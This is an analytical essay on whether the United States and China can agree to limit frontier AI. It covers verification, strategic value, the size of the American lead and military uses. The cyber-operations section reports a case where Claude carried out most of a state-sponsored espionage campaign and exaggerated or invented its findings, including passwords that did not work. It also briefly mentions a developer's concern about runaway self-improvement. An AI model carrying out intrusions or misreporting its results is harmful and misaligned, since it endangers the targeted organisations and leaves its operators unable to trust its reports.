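# The case that rival states cannot cooperate on AI safety: strategic competition, military value and verification

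## The argument and its terms

Experts in international security disagree about whether rival states could agree to limit artificial intelligence or jointly supervise its development. The question mainly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Many proposals for reducing the dangers of AI depend on both countries, because a government that slows its own developers gains little safety if the other country's developers continue. Some analysts consider such an agreement unachievable because AI is too important to national and military power and no state can check whether a rival is keeping to a limit. They conclude that governments should plan on separate development.

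Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, named three obstacles to a global limit: states cannot verify compliance, they follow their own interests, and AI brings too many benefits for the public to forgo. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy, recommends that governments shape the technology and build resilience against its misuse instead of trying to prevent its advance.

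Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, take a harder line. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while the rule of law would make American firms comply. They conclude that the United States would do better to deny its rivals chips and move quickly on AI.

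The broadest historical evidence comes from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared twenty-four military technologies. They found that states had almost never reached agreements on technologies that were both hard to tell from their civilian versions and widely used across the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

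The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wants a rapid détente between Washington and Beijing based on AI arms control. The two powers would together keep the most dangerous models from spreading to anyone else.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips in data centres. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Much of the dispute over verification arises because training a frontier model requires a great deal of physical equipment, while the finished model is a file.

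Koonin separates the use of AI from its development. Governments already regulate how domestic companies use AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, and he does not object to this. He is doubtful about limits on developing ever more capable models, work that many countries pursue and no single government controls.

Arms control refers to agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines the term to include binding treaties, customary law and even tacit restraint. By its standard, arms control succeeds only if it restrains what states do.

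Monitoring means collecting information about what another state does, and verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. Unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spying, needs no help from the state being watched. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, reports and on-site sensors, needs that state's permission, which it may refuse for fear of what else the inspectors would learn.

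### What an agreement would cost

Proposals differ so widely in what they would cost the signatories that one verdict on all of them is of little use.

The least demanding form of cooperation is an incident hotline, a channel on which one government warns another that an AI system has caused harm or escaped control. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up and to hold the talks that Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the hotline as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. The hotline does not slow either country's research or include any means of verification or enforcement.

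Advance notice of training runs would be a somewhat larger concession. Each government would tell the other before a developer on its territory began a run that used more than a set amount of compute, called the compute threshold. No developer would have to cancel a run, but the rival would learn when a larger model was coming.

Bans on particular uses would prohibit a few applications without restricting the models themselves. Koonin suggests three candidates: weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents, and AI-driven attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. Presidents Trump and Xi have agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though no written statement from their talks includes this agreement.

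A compute cap would restrict what a state may build. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined a version in which the NATO countries and China limit the compute used to train any model and raise the limit in stages as conditions allow. AI would still improve under such a cap, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute.

The most demanding proposal is to halt all progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to do this. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and each would check compliance for itself.

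The limits that require states to give up the least are not always the easiest to check. A ban on one use of AI takes little from a state, but it is hard to check because the banned act may be just a few instructions to a model that also has many legitimate uses. A cap takes far more, but it applies to data centres, which are easier to observe because they are large buildings full of chips, although analysts disagree about how much an outsider can learn from them. Koonin's template for a narrow deal is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works because a laboratory has to buy a physical product from a supplier, so the check is on the DNA trade rather than on the AI.

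### The argument in six steps

Put together from its main advocates, the case against agreement runs as follows.

1. AI is a source of national power. Governments will treat it as a strategic asset, something they will neither leave to the market nor share freely.
2. Much of that power is military. Better AI improves intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons, planning and logistics.
3. Rivalry makes restraint a losing choice. A state that holds back while its rival goes ahead accepts a disadvantage in security as well as in trade.
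4. States cannot verify compliance at an acceptable price. Either they see too little to catch a cheat, or they must show too much of themselves.
5. Violations would go unpunished.
6. States should therefore plan for separate development without agreement.

The claims about power explain why a state would be tempted to break a limit, but they do not rule one out. Nuclear weapons mattered enormously to Washington and Moscow, which still signed treaties about them. The argument depends more on the claim about rivalry, which in turn depends on the two claims that follow it. If a government could see that its rival was holding back, and could impose heavy penalties for cheating, it would no longer have to choose between racing and falling behind. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, based the case for a pact on this point, arguing that shared warning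 signs and enforceable brakes would make it workable without trust.

Verification and punishment can also fail separately. Dodge and Hochberg recall that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond, so better monitoring would not have helped. Conversely, a government that is willing to punish violations can do nothing about one it never detects.

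Some people who want or expect a deal accept much of this argument. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told the interviewer Liron Shapira that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt does not exist today. He still expects Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt quickly after an AI disaster that kills many people, and he wants the verification tools ready by then.

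Koonin's position shows that the argument's last step, from forecast to advice, does not follow from the earlier ones. A government may think an agreement unlikely and still fund ways to verify one, in case the odds change. Koonin wants public money for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave, partly because it would make later oversight easier.

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

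Writers on both sides call agreements infeasible without always saying what would go wrong. The word covers at least four different failures.

There may be no bargaining range, that is, no agreement that every party prefers to having none. If two states care only about relative gains, what each gains compared with the other, then any term that favours Washington hurts Beijing equally, and no term can please both. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this view when they write that China will join a framework only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. But two states that also fear a common danger, such as a war neither meant to start, can both gain from an agreement. Ferguson thinks a bargaining range exists now, because China is behind and so has reason to fear pre-emptive American action, while the United States, which spends more on interest than on defence, can hardly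 afford an uncontrolled arms race. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China wants to negotiate because it is behind, but they differ from Ferguson over what Beijing would do after signing.

An agreement may suit both states and still not be verifiable. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem in the dead zone even where both sides see benefits from mutual restraint. Unlike an empty bargaining range, this problem may have a technical solution, since a better sensor or a less revealing inspection could make an agreement possible without changing either state's interests.

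An agreement is not enforceable if states can detect a breach but cannot or will not punish it. Finke, who hopes for an agreement, assumes as the pessimistic case that great powers under a compute cap would have little material reason to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. Some proposals would strengthen enforcement by giving signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop the rest. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten (2026) found no structured way of judging whether such schemes would hold. The test they proposed is whether all computing capacity sufficient to break an agreement is under control. Enforcers would have to prevent states from acquiring computing resources outside the regime, detect any they acquired anyway, and keep resources inside the regime from escaping it. Koopmanschap and Barten found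 that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape and pay less attention to the other two tasks.

Finally, an agreement may work for a while but not last. Koonin expects the temptation to defect to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. He also argues that oncologists, farmers and software developers all want better AI, and that no administration could hold out against them indefinitely. That pressure would exist even between friendly states. Many treaties also have a clause letting members withdraw, to preserve their sovereignty. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing from a cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build. In a survey of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods.

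Of the four, a lack of durability is the least damaging to the case for trying to cooperate. CNAS counts several agreements as successes for the years they held, even though they later collapsed. A limit that lasted through a dangerous period could be worth having even if nobody expected it to be permanent.

### The strong thesis and the weak one

The strong thesis is that rival states cannot reach any kind of meaningful agreement on AI. The weak thesis is that they cannot agree on a comprehensive limit on its development. Sceptics often shift between the two, but the evidence for the weak thesis is much better.

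Koonin holds the weak thesis. He calls a comprehensive treaty futile but recommends targeted agreements on his three candidate uses. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", but say states could still set rules for behaviour, whose effects others can observe, instead of limiting capabilities. Under such rules, however, a victim could respond only after the damage is done. Dodge and Hochberg come closest to the strong thesis. They put the chance that a treaty will limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero", which someone who holds the weak thesis could also accept. But they also dismiss multilateral frameworks for AI altogether, as a diversion at best and in reality a means of attack.

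Whether the strong thesis holds depends on how "meaningful" is defined. If the word covers anything a government finds useful, the hotline of 2026 has already refuted the thesis. CNAS's test, which is whether an agreement restrains what states do, is fairer to the sceptics, because few of them object to talking. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes hotlines and voluntary norms but rejects binding commitments. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present.

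By that test, the two theses differ on the middle of the range, chiefly on bans on particular uses. CNAS thinks a ban on all military AI is likely infeasible but sees some potential for rules on specific applications. If one such rule demonstrably held back a great power, it would refute the strong thesis but not the weak one, since only a working limit on development itself counts against the weak thesis. If only the weak thesis is true, governments have reason both to expect separate development and to keep negotiating over particular uses.

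## Why states treat AI as a strategic asset

The case against agreement begins with the claim that AI is a source of national power. Governments have called many things "strategic", often loosely, and Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a stricter test. For Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, an asset is strategic if a country needs the attention of its highest leaders to secure its welfare against rival states. They write the test as a product:

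strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker, which leads a company or a single branch of the armed forces to invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalisation here means the extent to which those wider effects stay in one country instead of reaching its rivals, not public ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to infantry, but almost any state can make or buy them. The ITER fusion project is too large for any firm to attempt, but its results will spread among the 35 nations taking part.

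Externalities make an asset strategic in three main ways. In some industries, such as aircraft engines, starting early brings advantages that shut out latecomers. Other industries, such as railways, raise productivity across a whole economy. The third way is through dependence on a few suppliers who could cut a country off. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which were used to make explosives. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply.

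Oil is strategic in all three ways, while electricity was strategic mainly because it improved the rest of the economy. Nuclear weapons fit less well than their power suggests. Governments already own them, so private and national interests hardly diverge, and a state that has built them does not need a steady supply from abroad. AI is closer to oil. Ding and Dafoe found that it is also strategic in all three ways, but they considered its broad effect on the economy the most important.

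They also expected private investors to put too little money into AI because they could not capture most of the gains. That has not held for model building. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that private AI investment in the United States had reached $285.9 billion. The remaining externality is risk, since a company that releases a dangerous model, or loses its weights to a spy, bears only part of the harm. The third factor, how much of the benefit stays in one country, varies across AI, since chip factories stay where they are built while ideas cross borders in months. Knowledge of how to keep a model under control would score low on this factor, because a country gains little from its rival's accidents. A government could therefore treat AI as strategic and still share that knowledge.

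A government calling a technology strategic is weak evidence that it is. Ding and Dafoe recount that during the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, officials worried about a $17 billion trade deficit in high technology. That figure covered whole industries, including goods such as scales and cash registers. When analysts counted only high-tech products, they found a surplus of $3.5 billion.

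### General-purpose technology and the category-error claim

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, whereas most writing on AI and security treats AI as a new weapon. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which has great room for improvement, spreads into many uses across many industries, and delivers its full benefits only after other technologies have changed around it. Aircraft engines do not qualify because they keep improving but have few uses. When electricity reached factories, owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

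Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes the military balance slowly and through the whole economy. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to exploit electrification fully. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows this pattern, a state that limits it gives up weapons and also holds back the industries its armed forces draw on. In the short run, though, it gives up less than talk of a race implies, since the military benefits of electricity took decades to appear. Ding and Dafoe wrote before the current generation of models, and AI may well spread faster than electricity did.

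Dodge and Hochberg build an argument against arms control on the same distinction. Arms control, they say, works by counting weapons and capping the number. To apply it to AI is a category error, because AI is a general capability and states compete over what goes into it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write a phishing campaign at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would find the same inventory each time. (By the authors' own note, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument, after a conversation with one of them.)

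The argument works against any treaty that would count AI systems like missiles, but it is weaker against limits on inputs. The compute cap that Finke examined would apply to work done on chips, which are physical goods. Dodge and Hochberg answer that computing time, model weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped either. Yet they also want Washington to deny chips and chipmaking tools to its rivals, which requires officials to know where those goods end up. The two positions are compatible only because an embargo still slows a rival when some goods get through, whereas a party to a treaty needs to know that the other side is under the limit.

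Dodge and Hochberg say the American and Chinese governments both make the category error in the AI statements they released in July 2025. By Dodge and Hochberg's own description, neither statement includes a proposal to count or cap anything.

### What the two governments say about AI

The White House called its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Arbel and Tokson write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the plan sets global dominance as its main goal and likens the contest to the space race. The plan's stated reason is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain wide economic and military benefits. Dodge and Hochberg found only two mentions of China in the plan and complain that the administration lacks a geopolitical perspective.

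Later American measures mostly kept to this line. Koonin lists a December 2025 order that sought to override state AI laws, a March 2026 proposal for a single national standard, and a June 2026 order that invited frontier developers to share their models with federal evaluators. Participation under the June order is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as a licensing requirement. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Koonin sees a coherent philosophy in these measures but also some remaining interventionist impulses, since senior economic advisers had argued that companies should demonstrate that frontier models are safe before releasing them.

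Chinese plans place more weight on putting AI to use. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will boost many sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the later "AI Plus" initiative direct AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

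Beijing has a different document for the outside world, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 along with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for international cooperation, shared technology and common governance frameworks. Dodge and Hochberg, who are critical of Beijing, regard the proposed organisation as one in which Beijing would write the rules, and as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes.

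The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of strength. In public, the US talks about staying ahead and China talks about sharing, which is roughly what one would expect when the US is in the lead.

### Relative gains and decisive advantage

Suppose an agreement would make the United States better off by three units and China by two. If each government cares only about relative gains, China refuses, because it would lose one unit relative to the United States. No real government is so indifferent to a shared catastrophe, so the practical question is how much weight each gives to the difference in gains.

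AI would have very great strategic weight if the leading state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. No government could then accept second place. The political scientist James Fearon argues against this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear-armed states can destroy each other's cities, and Fearon does not expect even very advanced AI to remove that threat. An attacker would have to disable an opponent's whole arsenal in an operation it could never test beforehand. The opponent could cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose its moves by tossing coins, or hide small nuclear devices inside the attacker's country. It would therefore remain dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. Fearon concludes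 that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify intensive arms racing or a pre-emptive attack. He allows that AI able to brainwash generals or national leaders would defeat these precautions, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most serious problems.

Even if Fearon's argument is correct, it may not reassure anyone. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to refuse a limit, or to strike first, as one that is right.

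Even if neither expects total victory, a state that leads in AI and one that follows want different terms in an agreement to limit it. A freeze at present levels would preserve the leader's advantage. A common ceiling above both states' present levels would let the follower catch up, because the leader would have to stop once it reached the ceiling.

Dodge and Hochberg claim that China favours arms control partly because it trails in foundation models (the large general models on which developers build applications) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows the others down. The motive is plausible, but they infer it from China's situation and treaty record and quote no Chinese official citing it.

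Chinese officials give other reasons in public for wanting limits. They have warned that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If Chan is right that Beijing is not pursuing AGI, a ceiling on the largest models would restrict Beijing less than it would restrict Washington, whichever was ahead. Shared technology, which the 2025 plan requests, would also help a follower more directly than a limit would. None of this disproves the charge, since a government can fear a technology and also want its rival to slow down. A better test would be whether Beijing loses interest in limits as its models catch up.

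### The size of the American lead

How close China has come to the United States in AI depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, which it judged the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models.

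Comparisons of scores make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described it as "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported, because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, because when the leading models all do well on a test, a small difference in score can represent many months of progress.

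A single model release is a poor guide to a country's standing in AI. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. It also scored 32.2 per cent in a test of cyberattack ability, a skill that matters for security, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

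By late November the American lead seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put one leading Chinese model six to seven months behind, and suggested that the gap could reach nine. Chinese companies had lost access to some rented chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made their models harder to copy. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though some of that difference comes from a recent change of method.

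Even with a lead of that size, Americans still disagree about restraint. When Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that America was in danger of losing the race and used this to argue for light regulation, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to pace their development but holds that they can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and current policy implies that larger is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is psychological, in that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. If Qian is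 right, a wider lead would not by itself make Washington more willing to accept a limit.

### Civilian benefits and the politics of restraint

Koonin predicts that domestic pressure would erode any limit on AI, based on a contrast with nuclear weapons. Nuclear restraint was fairly easy to sustain, he argues, because the weapons' main use is mass destruction, and most states that went without them gave up something abstract. A limit on AI would require the public to forgo compounding productivity gains and benefits that are already arriving, such as faster drug development. Many Americans object to AI over jobs, bias, surveillance and energy use, but Koonin argues that they object to how companies and agencies use it, and that few of them want their country to leave the frontier. He also uses their concerns to argue for American leadership, because critics can use lawsuits and votes to put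 pressure on an American developer but not on one in an authoritarian state.

This argument is strongest against a long and complete halt. Models that existed when a limit took effect could go on serving hospitals and farms, and under a cap like Finke's, AI would continue to improve. The public would lose only the improvements that the limit prevented, and people seldom campaign for products they have never seen. Governments also restrict other technologies with large benefits. Arbel and Tokson mention prescription drugs, coal-fired power stations and cars. Those are domestic rules, however, and delaying a drug does not give another country a military advantage. The presence of a rival makes restraint harder to defend than the loss of civilian benefits does.

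### A race with no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. Military competition in AI has no end point like the Moon landing, which ended the space race, because each side keeps accumulating capabilities and the other can catch up. To win for good, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or force it to submit permanently with a credible threat of annihilation. Few people who talk about winning have said they mean any of these.

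Leads in AI also tend to shrink as methods spread to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also copy by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers, who used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

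Some leads last much longer. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where factories, capital and unwritten know-how have kept the leaders ahead for decades. Ding and Dafoe also argue that laggards do not always catch up in a general-purpose technology, since countries with a strong industrial base benefit more from it. Industrial capacity seems to spread more slowly than techniques. Consistent with this view, the American lead appeared to widen in the autumn of 2026, when Chinese developers found it harder to rent chips and copy American models.

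A larger exception would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. A lead of a few months might then grow into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks, but they concede that exponential gains would change their assessment. The possibility is no longer remote. According to Charles Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Anthropic expressed concern in June 2026 that its models might be nearing unmanageable levels of self-improvement, and it advocated a pause.

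The prospects for an agreement depend a good deal on whether a lead in AI erodes or compounds. If it erodes, a state risks less by accepting a limit for a few years, and a rival gains less by breaking it. But a small violation could be decisive if leads compound, and governments would then have most reason to refuse a limit just when the technology was becoming hardest to control.

States have previously limited strategic assets that they also feared. Charles Ferguson calls the treaties and controls around nuclear weapons remarkably successful, because few countries acquired the weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But he thinks an AI treaty would be unwise, because it would need universal compliance and the ingredients of AI weapons, such as drone designs, chips and open-source models, are already widespread and easy to hide. He thinks the United States and China could still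 keep some order among smaller powers if they were willing to cooperate.

Fearon thinks the two countries' most likely common interest is in preventing terrorism. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he predicts that AI's most worrying effect on security will be to make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons accessible to small groups. Such groups could threaten both countries. A defence against them is barely strategic under Ding and Dafoe's formula, because each country would benefit from the other's precautions. Fearon still expects cooperation to be extremely difficult, because the capabilities the two governments would need to restrict also have valuable civilian uses.

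## What AI is worth to armed forces

Sceptics of agreement also argue that much of AI's power is military. How much of that power a state would lose under a limit depends on which models its armed forces use. Some military systems need frontier models. Others use small specialised models for one job, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage, and these need so little training compute that a cap on the largest training runs would not affect them.

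### Intelligence and targeting

Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, began in 2017 as a specialised tool for finding objects of interest in drone footage, because analysts were receiving more than they could watch. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces its growth into a battle-management system. Maven now combines satellite images, sensor data and information about troops on both sides, proposes targets, and gives commanders options for attacking them. The software company Palantir is the main contractor. Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, was added later and lets users question the system in ordinary language. Claude also ranks targets by importance and assesses the effects of strikes, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*.

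Software could recognise objects in images before frontier language models existed, so a limit on frontier development would not affect Maven's object recognition. It would mainly affect the language layer, but the armed forces could keep the language models they already have.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the pace of the first day partly to AI, but argues that war still requires human judgement.

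How much AI contributed is hard to establish. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer said it let American forces do more than twice as much per day with far fewer analysts, but his company sells the system. Republic World reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but exercises are easier than wars. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed in Iran.

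Hitting more targets did not win the war. O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, nearly nine months after the war began. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A state that gave up this kind of AI would certainly be slower, but it is less clear that it would lose wars as a result. Speed might matter more against an opponent able to strike back at the same rate.

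Faster targeting has not clearly made strikes more careful. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined the early use of Maven in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can also change.

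### Planning, command and logistics

American planners want to connect the sensors and units of all their armed services so that commanders can decide faster. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explain that this strategy has three parts, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mostly in the second, to sort and analyse incoming information. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress towards these goals. The recommendation suggests that the Pentagon lacked a good measure of what its spending was achieving.

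The most widespread use is of commercial chatbots, which military staff can access through a portal called GenAI.mil. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Its version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The military is also adapting Maven to logistics, so that commanders can see their current supplies and test plans against different scenarios. The number of GenAI.mil users shows that staff find the chatbots convenient, but it doesn't measure whether supplies arrive sooner or plans improve.

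These tasks use frontier models, or models that were at the frontier when the Pentagon bought them, but they seldom need the next generation of models. A model that can draft a supply plan today could still do so if further development were capped.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle while the enemy jams its radio link must carry its model on board, which favours small, specialised models. Frontier models are more likely to be useful for coordinating many weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already offer command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically. These contractors have also partnered with frontier AI companies, whose models Fujimoto and Benz expect to augment existing military tools.

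Reliability is the main open question. Anthropic considers current AI too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Systems that keep a person involved have problems too. A Ukrainian drone developer said a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

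A state that accepted a limit on frontier development would therefore give up little capability in autonomous weapons, so governments that want to restrain those weapons would need rules about the weapons themselves.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations depend on frontier models more than any other military use. Anthropic has published two cases, and both concern general-purpose models.

Anthropic described one such campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 it detected a group using Claude to break into the systems of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each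 campaign. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Dodge and Hochberg put the number at roughly four, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's account.

The share of work done by AI indicates how much labour the attackers saved, but not whether they achieved anything human hackers could not have done more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. All these figures come from Anthropic, which could observe only the use of its own model. Anthropic also found that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools. The model was the only scarce tool, and they got it from a company in the United States, whose government they are most likely to spy on.

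A state can use frontier AI without developing it, which matters for any agreement. A limit on Chinese training runs would not have prevented the campaign, but better control of access to American models might have. Anthropic could investigate and ban the accounts because the model ran on systems it could monitor. No supplier could have done so if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

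The second case is the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a government could not easily limit the cyber ability of frontier models without also making them less useful to ordinary programmers.

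Anthropic gave access to the model only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In October 2026 it widened access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos, for security professionals who qualify. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the company only delayed the spread of an offensive capability. They are probably right, but a delay helps defenders who use it to repair the flaws.

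Anthropic argued that such abilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The case also supports a more cooperative conclusion, because the flaws were in software used around the world, including Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. When Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, Chinese users who install the update are safer too. An intelligence agency that had hoped to exploit the flaw loses that chance, so even within one government some officials will want the fix more than others.

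A limit on frontier development would thus hold armed forces back mostly in cyber operations. In targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons, they could still do a lot with specialised models and the frontier models they already have. In cyber operations, a new model can quickly make defences out of date, and the American lead is unusually large, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. Washington would have the most to lose from a freeze in this field, where it also has a great deal to protect.

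### How armed forces obtain commercial models

Armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that also sell it to the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Contract records released after a lawsuit show that the military works closely with all four, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

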